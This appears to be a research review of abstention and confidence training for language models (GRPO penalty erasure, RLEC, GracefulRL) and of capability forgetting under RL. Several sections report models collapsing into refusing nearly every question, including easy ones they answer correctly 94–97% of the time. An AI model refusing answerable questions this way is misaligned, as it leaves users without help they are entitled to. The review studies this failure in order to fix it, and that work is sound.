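With the three-valued reward, the best policy answers a question only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1+λ), but training doesn't always produce that policy. GRPO can remove the penalty from the update, so that λ = 9 trains a model almost the same way as λ = 1. A model can also end up refusing every question, including ones it would nearly always get right. Papers from July and October 2026 explain both problems and propose three repairs.

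### How GRPO erases the penalty

Suppose a model abstains once and answers wrongly three times on the same question. With λ = 1, the rewards are 0, −1, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. With λ = 9, every reward is nine times as far from the mean, but the standard deviation is also nine times as large, so the advantages are unchanged.

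He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, prove that this happens in any group with only two distinct rewards. If a share $\rho$ of the rollouts gets the higher reward, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{high}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}\qquad\qquad A_{\text{low}}=-\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

The reward values cancel out, so the size of λ affects only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. In the earlier group of 16, with 2 right, 6 wrong and 8 abstaining, raising λ from 1 to 9 increases the advantage of an abstention from 0.38 to 0.73 and halves that of a right answer, from 1.89 to 0.95. But such mixed groups were rare in the training runs of He and colleagues, and became rarer. Groups in which every rollout earned the same reward, which provide no training signal, came to dominate.

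The erasure can also move the threshold. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts abstain and one answers. The answer's advantage is +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whatever λ is. On average, the update therefore favours answering whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, which Che and colleagues describe as an effective penalty of 1. At λ = 9, an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 3 points on average, but the average update still makes the model more likely to give it.

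Once the model answers more often, the update has the correct sign again and pushes the answering rate back down. The answering rate therefore tends to settle at roughly one divided by the number of rollouts on questions where the model's chance of being right is between 50% and the intended threshold. The number of rollouts, rather than λ, then controls how often the model abstains on these questions. Che and colleagues checked part of this by training a four-parameter gate on top of a frozen 1.5B model. When answers were rarer than about one per group, the updates were about equally strong for penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

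Dividing by the standard deviation may also harm calibration. According to He and colleagues, Bereket and Leskovec showed in 2025 that removing the division reduces bias in the advantages and makes models less overconfident. In He and colleagues' own test, models rewarded only for correctness were about as accurate without the division (47.1% on average) as with it (47.3%). Other researchers they cite argue that the division makes training more stable and sample-efficient, so removing it could do more harm in other settings.

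### Why models ignored a threshold in the prompt

The erased penalty helps explain why the model trained by Wu and colleagues largely ignored the confidence thresholds in its prompts. They attributed this to noise from training on thresholds across the whole range. *Honesty over Accuracy* suggested instead that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every penalty.

Wu and colleagues had trained with GRPO and relied on the size of the penalty to teach the model how to treat different thresholds. In a much longer run, He and colleagues repeated the experiment. The abstention rates for thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90% stayed almost identical throughout, and doubling the rollouts per question from 8 to 16 didn't separate them. Their own method, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, does separate the rates, but they became almost identical again when the division was restored.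 This is good evidence that the division was a cause of the failure and that one model can learn many thresholds.

### How refusal spreads

A model can collapse into refusing everything even without this division. Che and colleagues explain why with a short calculation. Suppose the model first chooses whether to answer, and does so with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a number the network computes from the question. Let $m=q-\lambda(1-q)$ be the average reward for answering, where $q$ is the chance of being right, and let $v_0$ be the reference model's value of $v$. Abstaining earns 0, so the derivative of the reward minus the KL penalty is

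$$\frac{d}{dv}\Big[\sigma(v)\,m-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big]=\sigma'(v)\,\big[m-\beta\,(v-v_0)\big],\qquad \sigma'(v)=\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)$$

The $m$ term comes from the reward, and the β term comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards the reference model. Both are multiplied by $\sigma'(v)$, which approaches zero as the model stops answering.

For example, suppose the reference model answers 88% of the time, λ = 4.5 and β = 0.01, and the model would get a certain question right 95% of the time. If the model answers that question half the time, the combined push towards answering is 0.186. If it answers once in a thousand attempts, the push is 0.0008, about 230 times weaker, even though the expected reward for answering is the same.

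The model becomes less likely to answer such an easy question because it uses the same parameters for hard ones. In Che and colleagues' training data, four fifths of the questions were ones the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and the rest were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. At λ = 4.5, answering a question with a 25% chance of being right loses 3.1 points on average, while answering one with a 95% chance gains 0.7. Given their shares of the data, the hard questions push the model towards refusing about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push it towards answering. By the time the model has stopped answering hard questions, it may have almost stopped answering easy ones too, and the push that could correct this has faded.

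The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it penalizes total refusal very little, by only 0.02 points in the example. A penalty in the other KL direction would keep the answering rate from falling far below β, but it isn't the usual choice. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs, fades in the same way as the usual KL penalty. A filter like DAPO's, which discards groups with identical rewards and samples replacements, doesn't prevent the collapse either. It keeps each update strong, so the collapse takes fewer updates but just as many rollouts. With 8 rollouts per question and an answering rate of one in a thousand, 99.2% of groups contain only abstentions.

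The collapse into refusing every question is easy to mistake for progress because the average reward rises as the model stops answering. Refusing everything earns 0, which is more than the negative average reward for answering everything. In theory, the gap between the average reward and 0 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t after t updates. A developer would also need to track coverage, the share of questions the model answers, preferably on questions it is known to answer correctly.

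According to the theory, the collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on the training data, the decision to answer depends on parameters that the questions share, and abstaining is an action the model takes during training. If each question had its own parameters, for example, its answering rate would move towards the correct decision. The proofs also assume that the decision depends on one internal signal with a limited range. A real language model is more flexible, so the theory alone can't establish that such a model would collapse.

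### Collapse in language models

Che and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions with three random seeds. Each response had to begin with one of two designated tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, and refusing ended the response. They used RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the erased penalty can't explain the results.

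On 500 easy questions that were not in the training data, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to less than 0.01 within ten updates in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was below 0.00002. When the researchers made the model answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly.

A control run had no reward signal from the hard questions but was otherwise identical. The median stayed at 1.000, which shows that the hard questions caused the refusals on easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a fixed batch of questions was zero, compared with 108 in the control, and the KL gradient was less than a billionth.

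A single run with a 7B model started differently, because at the outset the model answered only 51% of the questions it could answer when given the option to refuse. Its median probability of answering still collapsed within ten steps, then stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median recovered somewhere between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and ended at 1.0, but the average ended at only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many easy questions. The theory predicts such a late recovery, but a developer with an ordinary training budget would probably have stopped long before it.

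These experiments deliberately used data on which answering everything loses points, and the two-token choice made refusal unusually easy to learn. Che and colleagues didn't test refusals written in free text. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on mathematics problems where the model could write "I don't know" as its final answer. A right answer earned 1, abstaining 0.4 and a wrong answer 0, so abstaining earned more on average when the model had less than a 40% chance of being right. After training with RLOO, Qwen3-1.7B abstained on every training problem. These runs had no KL penalty, so they show only that the reward gradient can fail.

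Arora and colleagues also trained a small network to solve mazes. It could try to reach the goal or retreat to a nearby safe square for a smaller reward. When that reward was 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. At 0.2 it still solved some mazes but soon stopped improving, and at 0.3 or more it always retreated. The network initially succeeded about 20% of the time, so the collapse appeared once retreating gave more reward on average than trying, which matches Che and colleagues' first condition. Entropy bonuses didn't help at any strength Arora and colleagues tried.

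### Why TruthRL did not collapse

TruthRL used the three-valued reward and still answered many questions. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, because TruthRL set λ to 1 and its developers therefore intended an effective penalty of 1. Its training prompts, which often included retrieved documents, may also have been easy enough that answering every question gained points.

The point about the penalty is convincing, but the one about the data doesn't fit all the results. On CRAG without documents, Llama trained only for correctness gave more wrong answers than right ones, so answering everything would have lost points at λ = 1. The TruthRL model still answered 55% of the questions. Answering everything would have lost only about 0.14 points per question, compared with about 2.4 in Che and colleagues' data, and training may have stopped before refusal spread further. In *KARL*, Qwen trained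 with the same reward abstained on 83% of NaturalQuestions, which may be a partial version of the collapse.

Che and colleagues also offer a rough warning sign, based on a score equal to a model's share of right answers minus λ times its share of wrong ones. If the score is negative, training with that λ will start by pushing the model towards refusal, provided that its refusals follow a sharp confidence threshold. At λ = 1, at least 33 of the models on the AA-Omniscience benchmark had a negative score when the benchmark launched. The best current models keep a positive score at much larger penalties. Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% right and 12% wrong, does so until λ is between 6 and 7. However, a positive score doesn't rule out a collapse.

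### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to take abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$, and a program withholds the low-confidence answers only when people use the model. The training score is

$$\alpha\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]+1-(Y-c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is RLCR's combination of correctness and the Brier score, with an adjustable weight α on correctness. The gradient of the expected score with respect to the confidence is $2(q-c)$. If a model reports 1% on a question it would get right 95% of the time, the gradient is 1.88, close to its largest possible value. The push is thus strongest where the confidence is most wrong, whereas the push on an abstaining model fades.

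The weight α needs to be above 1. When the confidence $q$ is accurate, the expected score rises with accuracy at a rate of $\alpha-1+2q$. RLCR uses α = 1, so the rate is $2q$, which approaches zero on questions the model almost never gets right. Che and colleagues used α = 2, which keeps the rate at 1 or above.

In a simulation where confidence was highly informative, the best possible policy would have answered 46.9% of questions. A model trained to abstain ended up answering none, and one trained to report confidence answered 44.2%. The 1.5B language model also improved in three runs on the data that had caused the collapse. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single 7B run ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

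Both models use a small added component to read confidence from the network's internal state, and that component was the weak point. At the start, it accepted only 47% of a set of questions that the 1.5B model got right more than 90% of the time. Che and colleagues didn't test confidence stated in words, where a fading factor can reappear when confidence is near zero. They expect the factor to do little harm there because language models usually start out overconfident.

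Arora and colleagues had mixed results with written confidence when they trained models with RLCR on mathematics. The 1.7B model's written confidence was always 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The 4B model used a wider range, but its accuracy on AIME peaked around step 400 and then fell while its Brier score kept improving. This pattern looks like the weakness a larger α is meant to fix, though neither paper tests whether it does.

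### GracefulRL

Arora and colleagues keep abstention as an action and change what training maximises. They treat it as one kind of fallback, a safe option for when success is unlikely. Other examples are undoing changes to a database or handing a task to another model. The fallback earns $c$, between the 1 for success and the 0 for an error, and $c$ is also the confidence threshold. Where ordinary training maximises the average reward, their method, GracefulRL, maximises

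$$(1-c)\log P(\text{success})+c\log\big(1-P(\text{error})\big)$$

The logarithm of a probability approaches negative infinity as the probability approaches zero, so a policy that always falls back has the worst possible value. Differentiating the logarithm also divides by the probability, which cancels the factor that makes the ordinary gradient shrink.

For example, when $c=0.8$ and 15 of 16 rollouts fall back, GracefulRL gives a success in the remaining rollout 0.2 more weight than a fallback, the same difference as in the ordinary reward. If the remaining rollout is an error, GracefulRL gives a fallback 0.053 more weight than the error, compared with 0.8 under the ordinary reward. One error therefore pushes towards falling back four times as hard as one success pushes away from it under the ordinary reward, while under GracefulRL the success pushes nearly four times as hard as the error.

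The new objective also has a different optimum. Suppose the model's accuracy on a question is fixed at $q$. If $q$ is at least $c$, the best policy still always answers. If $q$ is below $c$, the best policy answers with probability $(1-c)/(1-q)$, whereas under the ordinary reward it never answers. With $c=0.8$ and $q=0.5$, a GracefulRL model should answer 40% of the time and be wrong 20% of the time. These attempts keep some successes in the training data, but they cause errors that a model trained perfectly on the ordinary reward would avoid by abstaining.

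The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Each model learned five values of $c$, from 0 to 0.8, each indicated by a different sentence in the prompt. The most cautious sentence was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the 4B model's error rate was 8.9% with this sentence, compared with 79.1% when the prompt told it to always attempt an answer. Its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points.

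That is a very good trade wherever errors do serious harm, but 3.1 points is a sizeable loss for this model. With 79.1% of its answers wrong, it solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so it lost at least 15% of its successes. The figures also imply that at most two thirds of the answers it still gave were right, which is below the 80% threshold that $c=0.8$ represents.

At both model sizes, GracefulRL had more successes and fewer errors than RLCR with a confidence threshold. But the RLCR models were trained with an ordinary average reward, so part of the difference may come from the logarithm rather than the choice between abstaining and reporting confidence.

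The cautious behaviour carried over to other subjects to some extent. On AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, the 4B model's F1 score for abstaining rose from 0.472 at $c=0.2$ to 0.677 at $c=0.8$. This score combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declined with the share of its refusals that were justified. Qwen's own instruction-tuned 4B model scored 0.590. But 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would score about 0.62 on the pooled questions, only modestly below 0.677.

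One experiment used Minesweeper to test fallback over several decisions. A 4B model had 12 turns to open every safe cell on a board with six mines. Hitting a mine or making an invalid move counted as an error, and running out of turns counted as a fallback.

| Training | $c$ | Solved | Ran out of turns | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of success only | 0 | 67.4% | 15.6% | 17.0% |
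| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 16.6% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 20.8% | 5.6% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

At $c=0.5$, GracefulRL solved more boards than training for success alone and made about a third as many errors. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to stay safe leads the model to positions from which it can more easily finish the game. Without a fallback reward, errors were concentrated in later turns, when a risky guess was the only way to earn anything. The RLOO model hit no mines because it never finished a board.

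GracefulRL can still collapse. In the maze task with $c=0.8$, runs with 16 or 32 rollouts per update ended up retreating every time, and only the run with 64 kept some successes. The proof that the gradient doesn't fade applies to the exact gradient, not to an estimate from a limited number of rollouts. If every rollout in a group falls back, their weights are equal and the model learns nothing, just as in GRPO. The method therefore needs enough rollouts to sample a rare success, and a more cautious model needs more of them.

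Adjusting the fallback reward during training is a simpler alternative, but it failed on mathematics. The researchers kept this reward below the model's current success rate so that falling back would never earn a higher reward than trying. The 4B model's fallback rate rose to about 30%, then dropped below 0.5% around step 850, and the model went back to guessing.

### RLEC

RLEC, the method of He and colleagues, lets the user state a required accuracy $p$ in the prompt. The model should answer only if it is at least that likely to be right. RLEC uses GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, so the penalty of $p/(1-p)$ keeps its effect. That creates a new difficulty, because the penalty is 1 at a target of 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%, and questions with high targets can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by $(1-p)^b$:

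$$r=\begin{cases}(1-p)^b & \text{correct answer}\\ 0 & \text{abstention}\\ -p\,(1-p)^{b-1} & \text{wrong answer}\end{cases}$$

Scaling every reward by the same factor leaves the threshold at $p$. At a 90% target, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 9 when $b=0$, while a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9 when $b=1$. RLEC raises $b$ steadily from 0 to 1 during training. With $b$ fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the targets early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With $b$ fixed at 1, it never clearly distinguished them. So removing the division is not enough alone, because the relative size of the rewards also matters.

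He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 30 billion parameters on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the necessary paragraphs missing. They used no KL penalty and trained each model only once. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the 4B model's average abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Changing the target had little effect on TruthRL or on a replication of Wu and colleagues' method.

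The table compares RLEC with training for correctness alone and with RLCR. For RLCR, a program withheld answers whose stated confidence was below the target. The shortfall is how far accuracy among answered questions fell below the target, in percentage points, averaged over targets from 0% to 90%. In the net score, a right answer scores $1-p$, a wrong one $-p$ and an abstention 0. All figures are averages over the eight benchmarks.

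| | Forced accuracy, 4B | Shortfall, 4B | Net score, 4B | Forced accuracy, 30B | Shortfall, 30B | Net score, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 47.1% | 15.1 | 0.07 | 52.3% | 13.0 | 0.09 |
| RLCR with threshold | 46.4% | 15.6 | 0.17 | 52.1% | 9.2 | 0.15 |
| RLEC | 46.6% | 11.4 | 0.15 | 52.4% | 8.3 | 0.19 |

Forced accuracy stayed within about half a point of correctness-only training, so RLEC added caution without a noticeable loss of knowledge. Its advantage over RLCR is less clear. RLCR had the better net score at 4B and RLEC at 30B. The shortfall measure also penalizes RLCR harshly at 4B, because it counts a model that answers nothing as having zero accuracy. On four benchmarks, RLCR's shortfall was exactly 9.0 points, the score a model gets by meeting every target up to 80% and answering nothing at 90%. Without such cases, the two methods would have about the same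 shortfall.

RLEC offers finer control, at least in mathematics. On AIME problems, the researchers tested accuracy targets one percentage point apart, up to 95%. As the target rose, the model abstained steadily more often, and its accuracy generally met or exceeded the target, even for targets above the 90% maximum used in training. At low targets, raising the target removed wrong answers much faster than right ones. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so a program could not set a threshold between those steps.

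Confidence targets did little to make the model's answers about obscure facts more accurate. The 30B model's average shortfall on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, was 36.8 points, almost the same as the 37.2 points for correctness-only training. That implies an accuracy of about 9% on the questions it chose to answer, compared with 8.3% when forced to answer all of them, so a user who asked for 90% accuracy would still get mostly wrong answers. The model did abstain more often, which improved its net score from −0.31 to −0.13, but it was hardly any better at choosing which questions to answer. He and colleagues think errors on such questions mostly come from missing facts, which a confidence target can do less to fix. The training data may also be responsible, since it included mathematics and questions about supplied documents but no questions to answer from memory.

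RLEC also keeps abstention as an action, so Che and colleagues' argument about collapse still applies to it. With RLEC's mix of targets, answering every question breaks even at about 58% accuracy when $b=0$ and about 40% when $b=1$, so raising $b$ makes the condition that can lead to collapse less likely as training goes on. A developer who trained on much harder questions, or only on high targets, could still face that condition.

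## What happens to general capability

Reliability training is only worthwhile if the model stays useful for other tasks, and the results so far are mixed. RLEC kept forced accuracy within about half a point of correctness-only training, and Binary RAR hardly changed the average score on ten other benchmarks. But InstructGPT lost a good deal of reading comprehension until its developers mixed pretraining text back in. "Loss of capability" can also mean four different things, and each needs its own test.

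### Four kinds of loss

| Loss | What happens | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten knowledge | The model no longer knows a fact it knew before | Forced accuracy before and after training |
| Weaker performance on other tasks | The model writes worse code after training on, say, factual questions | Benchmarks that training did not target |
| Less varied output | Repeated attempts give nearly the same response | Share of problems solved at least once in many attempts |
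| Withheld knowledge | The model says "I don't know" where it would have been right | Coverage, together with forced accuracy |

An ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish lost ability from abstention. Gao, Huang and colleagues trained a Llama model with a fixed abstention reward, and its accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell by 11 points. But it also abstained on 28% of the questions, which could account for the whole loss. It answered about 74% of the remaining questions correctly.

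Forced accuracy can also mislead, because a model may know an answer but fail to write it in a usable form. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on new tasks and tested its older abilities in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tasks that need a free-form response, such as coding and mathematics, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. The two groups test different abilities, but the gap suggests that much of the damage was to the model's ability to write valid responses.

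### Does staying close to the reference model preserve capability?

The usual argument for the KL penalty as a safeguard has four premises:

1. The reference model has the abilities worth keeping.
2. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model on the training prompts.
3. A policy that is close on the training prompts is also close on other prompts.
4. A policy that is close to the reference model on some task does about as well on that task.

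The first premise is hard to dispute, since we measure losses against the reference model. The second depends on β and on a correct implementation, but a developer can check it by measuring the divergence.

The fourth has a proof. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, show that if scores on an old task range over an interval of width $B$, then

$$|\text{change in average score}|\;\le\; B\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}},\pi)}$$

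where the KL divergence covers whole responses to the old task's prompts. With scores from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of at most 10 points. At a divergence of 2 the bound is 1, so it rules nothing out. A response of 1,000 tokens reaches that with an average divergence of just 0.002 per token.

Premise 3 is the weak point. If the training prompts are all factual questions, training never computes the penalty on a request for code, yet it changes the parameters the model uses to write code. No theorem guarantees that a small change on one kind of prompt means a small change on another, so we have to look at experiments.

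### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that divergence on the new task does predict forgetting elsewhere. They finetuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or tool calls, and a 7B robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained many models with supervised finetuning and many with reinforcement learning, varying settings such as the learning rate. For the language models, the reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions for the supervised runs, and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones.

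The researchers then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, pronouns, following instructions and coding, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. They compared each method's best tradeoffs between the new task and the old ones. As scores on the new task rose, scores on the old ones stayed nearly level with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised finetuning. The fall was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a large loss.

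Next they looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method, and the best was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\pi)$ on the new task's prompts. Most of the evidence comes from a toy problem in which a small network learned to tell even digits from odd ones, with any even digit accepted as the label for an even image. The researchers measured how much the network forgot of how to classify pictures of clothes. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The KL in the other direction explained 93%, and changes in the network's weights or internal activations explained 34% to 58%.

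For the language models, the KL curve explained 71%. That is a strong relationship, but it leaves room for large exceptions.

The toy problem also allowed a test that would be impractical with a language model. The researchers worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, and used those for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So supervised training doesn't have to cause more forgetting, and how much it causes depends on what the model has to change to fit the examples.

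### Why sampling from the policy might help

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning reweights responses the model already gives. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly in wording A 20% of the time and in wording B 10% of the time, and answers incorrectly the other 70%. In theory, reinforcing the correct responses produces a policy that uses A two thirds of the time and B one third. This policy's divergence from the reference model is log(1/0.3), or 1.20, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct.

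Supervised training on examples that all use wording B gives a divergence of 2.30. If the examples use a wording that the reference model would produce once in a million responses, the divergence is 13.8. All three policies are always correct, but the last is much further from the reference model.

The proof that policy gradients find the closest policy makes an assumption about the set of possible policies that neural networks don't generally satisfy. It also concerns $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, while the best predictor of forgetting was the KL in the other direction. The experiments are more persuasive. On the chemistry task, a method that sampled from the policy and only imitated its correct responses behaved much like GRPO, while a method that used fixed data but also made wrong responses less likely behaved like supervised finetuning. Sampling from the policy therefore seems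 to matter more than training against wrong responses.

Che and colleagues showed that the KL penalty for refusing every question can be tiny, so a policy trained with an abstention reward can stay close to the reference model by this measure and still be useless.

### Retaining by Doing

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. They used a 70B Llama model to generate the supervised examples. They then tested each trained model on the other two tasks, competition mathematics and two safety benchmarks.

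The table shows the gain on the target task, then the average change on the others, in percentage points.

| Target task | Llama 8B, supervised | Llama 8B, GRPO | Qwen 7B, supervised | Qwen 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

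Supervised training on Countdown also damaged the Llama model's ordinary chat ability. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero, but was 42.0% after GRPO.

The KL penalty doesn't explain the difference. GRPO gave a similar tradeoff with β = 0.05 and with no penalty, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare rollouts within a group, learned less than those trained with GRPO in most cases but also forgot little. Fresh data did reduce forgetting. Supervised finetuning on the model's own correct responses caused severe forgetting when the model generated them all before training, but little or none when it generated new ones at the start of each pass through the data. This requires much less computation than sampling at every step.

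Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did, with a correlation of 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. Two runs with the 1B Llama model show why. GRPO on Countdown produced a KL divergence of 70.6 on that task's prompts and no loss on other tasks. Supervised training on MMLU produced a smaller divergence of 48.4 but a loss of 28.9 points. The same divergence can evidently accompany different amounts of forgetting when it is measured on different prompts, which is the worry about premise 3.

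### Supervised finetuning with gentler settings

Both studies may have made supervised finetuning look worse than it has to be. Joshi and colleagues reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons with three random seeds each. They first reproduced the heavy forgetting, then lowered the learning rate and batch size. The figures are again the gain on the target task and the average change on the other tasks.

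| Model and target | Supervised, original settings | Supervised, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

For the 8B model, nearly all the forgetting disappeared, and the model learned more when MMLU was the target. At 1B, GRPO still caused less forgetting. The comparison probably understates what GRPO can do, because supervised finetuning received extra tuning while GRPO ran with one configuration per setting.

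It also doesn't overturn *RL's Razor*, whose supervised runs covered a range of settings, including the learning rate and batch size that worked well here for Llama 8B on MMLU. The choice of teacher may explain part of the difference. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), examples written by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, whose own responses are more like the teacher's. The Qwen3 model even beat the reinforcement learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that it hadn't trained on.

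Reinforcement learning does cause forgetting when a model trains on one task after another, so a judgment based only on single tasks would be too generous to either side.

### When reinforcement learning forgets

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which takes both images and text, on five recent tasks in sequence: medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. Its average on 11 outside benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 44.9% with supervised finetuning. Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting, but the 6-point loss is not negligible. Adding a KL penalty on the current task's prompts raised the 4B model's final average on the five tasks from 48.5% to 52.2%, but brought no consistent gain across model sizes.

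Forgetting can also happen within a single subject. *ReSI-Math* (2026) describes training a model on one mathematics problem at a time. Training again on an earlier problem raised the model's successes on it from 11 to 16 out of 16 attempts, but successes on related problems it had mastered fell from 64 out of 64 to 23. The average on the full test fell much less, from 80.2 to 78.5, so a developer looking only at that average could easily miss the loss.

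Several other results weaken the case for KL divergence as a general predictor:

- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that a larger divergence came with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each correlation rests on only six models.
- Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that a 3B model kept more of its earlier abilities after reinforcement learning than after supervised finetuning, despite a larger divergence. They measured it on the older tasks themselves. This doesn't contradict the bound above, which limits the possible loss without predicting its size. Their reinforcement learning run also started from the supervised model, so it isn't a clean comparison of the two methods.
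- *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that sampling from the policy was not enough to prevent forgetting in robot-control models. They also needed a large pretrained model and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters.

A small divergence on the training prompts is therefore a useful sign, but a developer still has to test the other abilities directly.

### Less varied output

A model can keep its average scores and still lose variety in its responses. Kirk and colleagues (ICLR 2024) found that RLHF generalised better than supervised finetuning to new kinds of input but made responses much less varied. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) likewise describes RLHF models as having low entropy, meaning they put most of their probability on a few likely responses.

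For problems with checkable answers, researchers measure a related property with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves each of two problems 30% of the time therefore has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@8 of 94%. If training makes it always solve one problem and never the other, pass@1 rises to 50%, but pass@8 falls to 50%.

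Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, in mathematics, coding and problems with images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original 32B model solved about 9% more of the problems when both models had 128 attempts at each. The researchers concluded that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ones.

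Because a model can reach a correct final answer by luck if it has enough attempts, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the school mathematics problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so luck explains little of the success on these problems. The numbers for the harder AIME problems were too small to settle much.

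### The replies to Yue and colleagues

Later studies disagree about when the set of solvable problems grows or shrinks. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes training a trillion-parameter model, reports that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that the set may shrink at first and grow after prolonged training.

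The effect also depends on the task. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a 7B model that could search documents. Reinforcement learning widened the set of questions it could answer when one search had to build on another, but not the set of pure reasoning problems it could solve. Supervised finetuning on the same data shrank the set of search questions by as much. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability, which would reconcile such results. This fits how GRPO works, since the model learns nothing about how to succeed from a group with no correct rollout.

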